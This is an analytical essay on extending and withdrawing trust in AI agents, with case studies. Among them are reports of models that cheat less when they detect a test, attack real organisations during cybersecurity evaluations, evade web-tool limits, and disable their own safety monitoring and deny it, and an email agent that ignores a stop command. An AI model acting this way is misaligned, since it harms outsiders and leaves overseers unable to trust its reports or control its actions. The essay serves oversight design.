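*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what the treacherous turn would predict.

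The researchers, who work at OpenAI, then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for improved their results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. An agent that believes a test is measuring persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. The results are reassuring about how the six models behave in situations that already occur in real use, but there is no real use to compare against for stakes that no model has yet faced.

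*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that found a change in the more worrying direction. The models worked on a task that deliberately included an opportunity to cheat, with or without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
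| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a gate allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass with the added line and fail without it. The line also described what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's purpose matters more than the bare fact that it is a test. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, which peralice chose because it had been the most informative in earlier work, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

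Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that contained accidental flaws. If a model mainly avoids cheating when it recognises a trap, its low cheating rate on traps will make it look more honest than it is.

After an incident during an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic and AISI both tested models and found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. A developer needs to know which, since only an improvement from training would carry over to real work.

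Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident, in which the model had tried to attack real people outside the evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An agent that misbehaves whenever it believes the world is simulated is safe only if that belief is never wrong. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

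### Choices the record never contained

An agent can disappoint its users at higher stakes without having faked its earlier good behaviour. Suppose a company tells its assistant to reduce the number of unpaid invoices. At first the assistant can only send reminders, and it writes 10,000 polite and effective ones. Then it gets permission to edit the accounts, and it marks the oldest unpaid invoices as paid. It was following the same instruction throughout, but at first it could only do so by sending reminders.

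Bostrom gives a more extreme example. An AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Eventually it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which fulfils the goal as written more reliably than good service did.

The 10,000 reminders are no evidence of how the assistant would handle editing accounts, because none of them gave it that choice. New choices can also appear when nobody has changed the permissions. A more capable model may find a route that its predecessor couldn't, which is one possible reason why overreach rose with capability in the Drift Benchmark. Longer tasks can also create new choices. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents in which it mattered where a whole sequence of actions was leading, as well as whether each action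 was allowed. It concluded that tests should be as long as real tasks.

This kind of failure is easier to find than a treacherous turn, because the assistant isn't hiding anything. If the company gives it a copy of the accounts in a sandbox, it will probably mark the invoices as paid there too. So each new permission needs its own test, however good the assistant's record was without that permission. Even these tests may stop working for a very capable system. Bostrom adds that an AI that has found such a route but is still too weak to use it safely might hide the idea until it is stronger.

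### Evidence from ordinary use

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. A model that OpenAI had not yet released then wrote the next reply. The model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

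The researchers used the replies to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. For forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. But overall it did no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the model's tools faithfully. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

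Testing a new model on old conversations is a good way to forecast common problems, but forecasting rare ones takes a very large sample, as the rule of three implies. The method is much less useful for predicting behaviour when the stakes rise. It can show whether the new model already cheats in small matters, but not what it would do with its first access to a bank account, because the old conversations contain only the choices that the old model had.

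### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can study a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses an experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its developers identified patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content and weakened them. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests had apparently depended on recognising that they were tests. A normal test would not have revealed this dependence, though the result is hard to interpret exactly because weakening one pattern can disturb others.

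Such evidence can move the 10% that clean actions left unchanged. Suppose an internal examination would detect a hidden aim in 80% of bad agents and would wrongly raise an alarm about 5% of sound ones. If it finds nothing, the chance that the agent is bad falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

Nobody knows how often the examination detects a hidden aim. A developer can estimate this by training some models to have hidden aims and counting how many the examination detects, but an aim that arises by accident may look different inside the model.

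Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with what their developers intended) that affects their behaviour everywhere. Its four arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how the company trained these particular models, and the company's alignment assessment.

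The two arguments about training are the most useful against the treacherous turn, because they don't depend on the model behaving honestly when tested. But they support a weaker conclusion than the other arguments, only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Experience with earlier models is also evidence from lower stakes. The limitations Anthropic lists for its case include that models may notice evaluations more often than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

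### Steps that the company can afford to get wrong

A company can also limit what it would lose if it has misjudged the agent. Suppose the refund agent handles 20 claims a day and staff would notice a burst of false refunds within a day. With a limit of €50 per refund, the company can lose at most €1,000. If the agent would start to cheat above €300, a company that keeps doubling the limit would find out at €400 and lose at most €8,000, while one that jumps straight to €5,000 could lose €100,000.

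An agent that plans to cheat may wait until it has the highest limit it expects to get. The company should therefore set a ceiling based on the loss it could survive, and no clean record should raise it. The calculation also has to include every copy of the agent. If 1,000 shops use the same model with a limit of €400, all the copies could start cheating on the same day, and the shops could lose a total of €8 million before anyone reacted.

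Some steps can't be made safe by limiting the damage an agent could do. If an agent controls the only backups of a hospital's records, one bad action could do more harm than the hospital can recover from, and there is no smaller version of that action to try first. The company has to check each action instead. For example, a program that blocks the deletion of any backup until a second copy exists works equally well whether the agent is honest, mistaken or waiting for an opportunity to do harm, as long as the agent can't alter the program.

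## Withdrawing trust and restoring it

A cap on losses limits the damage when a company has misjudged its agent, but someone still has to notice the problem and withdraw the permission. How well they do this depends mostly on the preparations the company made while the agent was behaving well.

### Noticing and stopping

The harm that an agent does before it loses a permission is roughly

harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop).

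A faster off switch shortens the time it takes to stop an AI agent, but not the time it takes to notice a problem, which may be longer. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incident it found in that review dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another from January, which the first search missed and the company found only in August, about seven months after it happened.

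The company has since automated part of this. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier now looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Because Anthropic chose the trigger beforehand, nobody has to decide during an incident whether it is serious enough to stop the work.

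The refund company could also decide in advance that if two customers in one day report money sent to the wrong account, the agent goes back to drafting refunds for clerks to approve. This fallback works only if the company still has clerks who know how to check refunds. An online shop that rolls back a canary release just redirects customers to the old version, but the refund company also has to deal with half-finished work. If the agent loses its permissions after cancelling an order but before returning the money, the customer has neither the goods nor the refund.

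### Monitors within the agent's reach

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had disabled or weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them then denied it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off and had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

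If an agent can switch off its monitor, the monitor's record is a poor basis for withdrawing trust or extending it. A clean record could mean either that the agent behaved well or that the monitor was off.

The company can run the monitor under an account that the agent can't use. It can also treat silence from the monitor as an alarm. For example, the monitor could send a signal every minute to the software that grants permissions, and the agent would drop to its fallback after two missed signals. The agent would also be demoted if a loose network cable interrupted the signals.

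### Quick demotion, slow promotion

The Digital Apprentice, described earlier, demotes an agent automatically but promotes it only when a person agrees. This asymmetry makes sense when wrongly promoting an agent does much more harm than wrongly demoting one. If the refund company demotes a sound agent, customers wait longer for their money, but if it promotes a bad one, it may pay false claims for months. The company also learns more from a failure than from a success.

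Frequent false alarms make automatic demotion wasteful. Suppose the agent goes wrong on one working day in 500, the monitor flags 95% of those days, and each demotion lasts five working days while staff investigate.

| Sound days that set off an alarm | Alarms that are real | Working time spent demoted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 34% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, more than nine in ten alarms are then false. If each demotion costs €1,500 in clerks' time, the company spends about €17,000 for every real problem it catches. That is worth spending to avoid a €100,000 loss, but not a €1,000 one. After investigating ten false alarms in a row, staff may also start to restore the agent without investigating.

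Shajari points out that attackers could also exploit automatic demotion by repeatedly feeding a system evidence that makes an agent look bad, so that it stays out of action. Shajari recommends treating a confirmed security failure differently from an ambiguous change in behaviour. The refund company might stop the agent at once if someone has tampered with the agent's software, but only lower the agent's limit from €5,000 to €50 if its decisions look a little odd.

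It also helps to set a stricter threshold for restoring a permission than for keeping it. If the agent loses a permission when clerks correct more than 5% of its work and regains it at 4.9%, it may lose and regain the permission every week. Restoring it only at 3% would prevent most of this, but would keep some good agents demoted for longer.

### Epochs

Demotion can also fail because of timing. An agent may have actions waiting in a queue that somebody approved before the demotion. Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, a system that Shajari proposes, is designed to catch these. The system recalculates what an agent may do whenever a relevant change occurs:

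1. The owner sets a ceiling, which no evidence can raise.
2. The system keeps only evidence that is both valid and applicable. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and still in date, and applicable if the present conditions match those it assumed.
3. The remaining evidence supports certain claims, such as "this agent can trade safely without approval".
4. A policy turns the supported claims into limits on what the agent may do, always within the ceiling.
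5. If the limits change in either direction, a counter called the epoch goes up by one.

Evidence can remain valid but no longer apply to current conditions. For example, a trading agent's test report from a calm month is still valid during a market crash, but it doesn't apply to the crash, so the permissions based on it lapse.

Suppose the system approves an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before another program submits the order to the broker, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A program that checked only whether the order had been approved would send it. Under this scheme, the enforcement point compares the order's epoch with the current one and refuses the order, which then needs a complete new approval under epoch 42.

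The epochs in Shajari's tests were 1, 2 and 3. The tests used a trading agent and a simulated broker, and in one of them only the market changed:

| Epoch | Market | Largest order | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Like the one in its evaluation | $10,000 | Trade live without approval |
| 2 | Unfamiliar | $1,000 | Propose simulated trades for a person to approve |
| 3 | Like the one in its evaluation again | Restored | Trade live without approval |

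The owner's ceiling was $30,000 throughout. In a separate test, the system refused an order from epoch 1 after the epoch had advanced to 2, and nothing reached the broker. A harmless change to the colours of the agent's dashboard did not advance the epoch, so it did not interrupt the agent's work.

The policy determines how far the agent's authority shrinks. After the same loss of evidence, a more risk-tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with orders of up to $5,000. The system consistently enforces whatever limit the owner sets, even a reckless one.

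These tests covered contraction and recovery in one simulated domain, using scenarios that Shajari designed for them. They did not cover staged growth, in which an agent starts with low limits and earns larger ones. Growth is harder than recovery because somebody must decide that new evidence is enough, whereas in these tests the old evidence applied again once the market returned to normal. Shajari suggests gathering new evidence through simulated trading, but warns that it can't fully show how the agent would cope with real losses or partly filled orders.

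The epoch also can't reflect a change that nobody has noticed. In a benchmark, recalculating an agent's authority took about four millionths of a second, so in practice nearly all the delay would come from detecting the change. If the broker accepts the order just before the epoch changes, it is too late to refuse the order.

### After a model update

A new version of the model changes the agent, so the evidence about the old version may no longer apply. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading firm replaces its model with one it has tested less. The agent keeps the same name, login and owner, but it is now allowed only to analyse shares and make recommendations. The same reasoning applies to an agent that rewrites its own memory or learns new skills, even if it becomes more capable.

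Reopening every permission after every update would be wasteful. The company can instead go back to the reason for each one and ask whether the update affects it. For the office assistant, that might give:

| Permission | Reason for trusting it | After a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared folder | The login has no write access | Keep |
| Pay invoices that match a purchase order | A script checks each payment | Keep, if the script is unchanged |
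| Send mail to colleagues | 200 clean drafts by the old model | Return to drafts until the new model passes |
| Choose between two suppliers | A good record with the old model | Return to recommendations |

Even the first two rows are worth rechecking, because a more capable model may find a way around the login or the script that the old one never found. The method also relies on a complete list of reasons. If the company forgot to record that the assistant's spending limit depended on a particular model, the limit would stay in place after the update without anyone noticing. Shajari's prototype has the same weakness, since it tracks only the dependencies that its developers declared.

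Retesting can take less staff time than the original test. The company can give both models the same 1,000 past emails and have staff read only the cases where the replies differ in substance. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

Frequent updates can also leave too little time to rebuild a track record. If a vendor changes its model every month and the assistant needs six weeks after each change to earn a permission back, the assistant will never regain it. The company would then have to stay on each version for longer or rely more on checks that don't depend on the model.

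### Suspending live internet access

Withdrawing a condition is sometimes simpler than withdrawing a list of actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on the live internet:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
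- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of Claude's own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic judged the cases to have had minimal real-world impact, but cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

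Claude had already worked around narrower limits, so blocking a few more websites might not have been enough. Removing all live access protects outsiders better, but a test on a saved copy of the web can't fully show how a model treats live websites, and the model may more easily recognise it as a test. If Anthropic restores access, it could do so in stages, for example by letting models read approved live sites before letting them submit forms.

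OpenAI faced a similar decision about the long-task model whose internal use it had paused. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that, before restoring limited access, the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught significantly more of the bad actions, and OpenAI classed the remaining failures as low in severity. A company should do at least this much before restoring a permission. A replay tests whether the safeguards handle known failures, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

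### Boeing's production cap

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had longer to work out how to restore trust. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Everyone on board survived. Investigators found that workers at the factory had removed the plug for a repair and that the aircraft had left without the four bolts needed to hold the plug in place.

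The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure and barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 a month. Airlines began returning aircraft to service within days, as each one passed inspection, but the production limit stayed in place for almost 21 months.

The aircraft returned so much sooner because mechanics could check each door plug directly. Nobody can check a factory's habits in that way, so the FAA had to judge them from a record. It gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for improving quality, and the two agreed to track six measures:

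- the share of employees who were proficient at their jobs;
- hours spent correcting defects in parts that arrived from suppliers or other Boeing plants;
- shortages of parts from suppliers;
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly;
- unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory;
- quality problems found before delivery.

Counting accidents would have been far too slow. At 42 aircraft a month, six months of production is 252 aircraft. Even if none had a dangerous defect, the rule of three would only show that fewer than about 1.2% of aircraft do, and that limit is too high for passenger aircraft. Rework and unfinished jobs are much more common, so they can show a trend within months. But they are indirect measures, and a factory could improve on all six while a different kind of mistake went unnoticed.

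For more than a year, the cap hardly affected output. Boeing delivered 265 737-family aircraft in 2024, an average of 22 a month, partly because of a strike. It reached a rate of 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025. After that, it could not increase production further unless the cap was raised.

In September 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to issue some of its own airworthiness certificates again, citing a thorough review of the company's production quality. It had withdrawn that right for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two of the planes crashed. The FAA and Boeing would now issue certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare the results. If its inspectors keep finding faults in their weeks and Boeing finds almost none in its own, Boeing is probably missing some.

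In October 2025 the FAA raised Boeing's production limit from 38 to 42 aircraft a month. It said its inspectors had extensively reviewed the production lines. Boeing planned to seek later increases of five aircraft a month, at least six months apart, which would leave time to see the effect of each. However, the published summary of Boeing's plan named the six measures without giving the values that would justify an increase, so outsiders couldn't tell how demanding the standard was.

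### When people depend on the agent

The FAA could hold production down for so long partly because airlines had other aircraft to fly. Withdrawing trust from a system is harder when its users have no alternative.

Suppose a suspected fault in the refund agent would cost the company €100,000 if it is real. In the first month, going back to clerks for a week costs €2,000, so stopping the agent makes sense once the chance of a fault exceeds 2%. A year later, most of the clerks have left and refunds pile up whenever the agent stops, so the same week costs €50,000. The manager now needs to be 50% sure the fault is real before she stops the agent, even if she is just as careful as before.

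This is another reason to set triggers early, while stopping the agent would cause little disruption. The company can also limit the disruption by having clerks handle a tenth of the refunds and by running without the agent for a day every few months. Both measures cost money while the agent is working well, so they are obvious targets for budget cuts.

Users may also object to a withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers, including some who work on AI safety, complained sharply when Anthropic limited a model's abilities in June 2026. One of them, Nathan Lambert, objected in particular to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Telling users in advance which events will trigger a withdrawal might reduce such anger, though they would still lose access.

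Companies do sometimes accept the disruption of withdrawing a system. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and who saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, even though this slowed its own work.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Revoking a permission affects only what the agent does next. It can't undo an email to a competitor or the deletion of a file's only copy. A company deciding whether to grant a permission that allows such actions therefore can't rely on being able to revoke it later.

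A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If the company holds every payment above €1,000 for 24 hours, a clerk who spots a problem in that time can still cancel the payment. The company should check the agent's authority just before the money leaves, because the agent may have lost that authority during the delay.

Earlier actions can also keep having effects after the company revokes the agent's login. The agent may have set up a monthly payment, given another agent a password or scheduled a program to run at night. The company needs to record all such actions from the day the agent starts work, because an agent that has just lost its permissions may not list them reliably.

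## Cases in which permission ran ahead of the evidence

A company can revoke a permission only after it realises something is wrong, and by then the system may have hurt somebody. This happened with a radiation machine, an airliner, a fleet of driverless cars and, in 2026, several AI agents. In each case people had some reason to trust the system, but they trusted it to do more than their evidence covered.

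### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of the way, it hit the patient directly.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), trusted much of the software because of its record on the Therac-20, and now relied on it without many of the older machine's hardware interlocks. AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining where the figure came from.

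After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found one of the Therac-25's faults in a Therac-20. When new students typed in treatment settings in an unusual way, the machine sometimes blew a fuse and shut down. The fuse had protected patients from a dangerous software fault, but the people using the machine had seen the shutdowns only as a nuisance.

The Therac-25's own record was also misleading. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the machine treated more than 500 patients over two years before it gave two patients massive overdoses in March and April 1986. The fault appeared only if an operator corrected the settings within about eight seconds, and the operators had become faster with practice. By the rule of three, 500 treatments without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, assuming people keep using the machine in the same way.

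AECL had received warnings by then. Patients suffered overdoses in Georgia in June 1985 and in Hamilton, Ontario, in July. AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault, but it suspected a switch, changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its machine modified that September, and the machine overdosed a patient in December. AECL had restored its trust in the machine based on a repair it could not test against the original fault.

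Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software, because nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner also warn against treating the case as typical, since most computer-related accidents have come from omissions in the requirements, not from coding errors. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may not be independent of the software it is supposed to guard against.

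### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS became much more powerful during development, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing expanded the original design:

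| | First design | Aircraft as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | High | High and low |
| What it had to detect | A high angle of attack and a high G-force | A high angle of attack, measured by one sensor |
| Largest stabiliser movement in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains that MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it if the sensor still showed a high angle. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

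Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker with better safeguards. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. The tanker's pilots could switch the system off by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing did reassess the MAX version after expanding it in 2016. The company had rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after pilots repeated the assessment in a simulator. However, the engineers had made the simulated stabiliser move without simulating a fault that would cause it to move. On a real aircraft, the faulty sensor that started MCAS could also shake the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings. The crews of the aircraft that crashed therefore had to recognise several problems at once, which the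 simulator pilots had not had to do. Boeing also assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would react immediately.

The FAA approved the aircraft without fully understanding how much the software could do. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees did the work on the FAA's behalf. The Columbian reports that the agency also relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

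Boeing replied that it had told regulators about the expansion many times and that FAA staff had seen it during flight tests. That is compatible with the inspector general's findings that FAA flight-test staff knew, but that key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, similarly found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one.

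Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant, because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, so they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost," according to a record of their discussion. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved a more powerful design for MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. An FAA official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

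Boeing had several warnings before the aircraft entered service. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly cited this in internal documents but did not tell the FAA. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with that vulnerability.

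The clearest warning about the Boeing 737 MAX was the Lion Air crash, which killed all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault but left the aircraft in service. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Boeing was still working on the fix in March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after other aviation authorities had.

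### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, received permission in small steps. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let it carry passengers in driverless cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in the city at any hour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), the companies could already offer such rides for free. The vote therefore changed their business more than their driving, although fares gave both companies a reason to put more cars on the road.

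The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) shows that Cruise had to satisfy Commission staff that it had met the existing requirements and had a complete plan for keeping passengers safe. Such a plan covers things like how passengers find the right car, how they contact the company during a ride and what happens if somebody threatens them. The plan doesn't measure how well the car drives or how it behaves around people outside it. Cruise argued that its cars' technical performance was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued a separate permit.

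City officials objected. Between late May and the end of 2022, emergency callers had reported 92 driverless cars that stopped unexpectedly, and most of them belonged to Cruise. Its cars had also blocked buses, obstructed a fire engine and run over a fire hose. As gates on expansion, the city asked the commission to set measures of readiness, publish the results for at least 30 days before any increase and let the fleet grow only in fixed increments. The commission's staff decided the objections were not valid grounds for a formal protest, partly because they reopened earlier decisions, and treated them as comments. The commission acknowledged the problems but left them for later rules.

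The commission also received 39 letters in support, including some from organisations of blind and disabled people who expected to travel more easily and would have had to wait longer for that benefit if approval had been delayed.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Fortune (2024) reports that the car had wrongly classified the accident as a side collision.

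The car's fallback was to pull over. This is a sensible response to most minor collisions, but here it did further harm because the software chose it after misidentifying what had happened. Tests of the fallback after ordinary collisions would not have revealed this problem.

The August vote did not clearly cause the accident. Cruise could already run driverless cars throughout the city at all hours, so the same accident could have happened under the old permission. The city's list of blocked buses would not have predicted it either. The case is better evidence that the commission based its decision on the wrong measure than that this step was too large.

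Cruise then made it harder for regulators to judge the risk. The morning after the accident, its employees tried to show federal regulators a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon left out the dragging. Cruise sent the full video the same day, but it did not correct the report or mention the dragging in another report ten days after the accident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's driverless permits before the end of the month. According to InsideEVs, the state commission also accused Cruise of withholding the video and information about the dragging from it.

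Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The federal safety regulator had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. A law firm that Cruise hired interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators in the spoken briefings. This doesn't contradict the later admission, which concerned a written report. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that General Motors was also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

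### A test inbox and a real one

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, and she had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. Her real inbox was much larger, and the job soon produced more text than the model could handle at once. The software condensed the earlier part of the conversation and dropped her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

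The weeks of good behaviour were evidence, but only about an inbox too small to cause this problem. Testing the agent on a full-sized copy of her inbox would probably have exposed the problem without risking any mail. She could also have withheld the agent's permission to delete messages.

### A closed test that was open

Anthropic ran models in its cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards and told them they had no internet access, but the connection was open. It had seemed to have a stronger reason to trust these models, because a model can safely attack everything it can reach if it can't reach anything outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Nobody had decided to widen the models' permissions, but the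 instruction to find a secret on another machine set no limits on where to look.

Four models entered real organisations' systems in seven test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used what it had collected to get into a security company's systems. Two of the affected organisations did not notice anything until Anthropic contacted them.

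Checking the network before each test would have supplied the missing evidence about the connection, and live monitoring could have caught the first incident. Evidence about the models was also incomplete. Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in earlier models, but it had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

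Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because it had told the models they were offline. It revised this view in September, after a longer investigation. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. A third model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by luck.

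Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, but isolation would also have left the models' recklessness undiscovered. According to Anthropic, the July incident at AISI, described earlier, happened after the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

The investigation also found that some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them into classifying the model's environment as simulated. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

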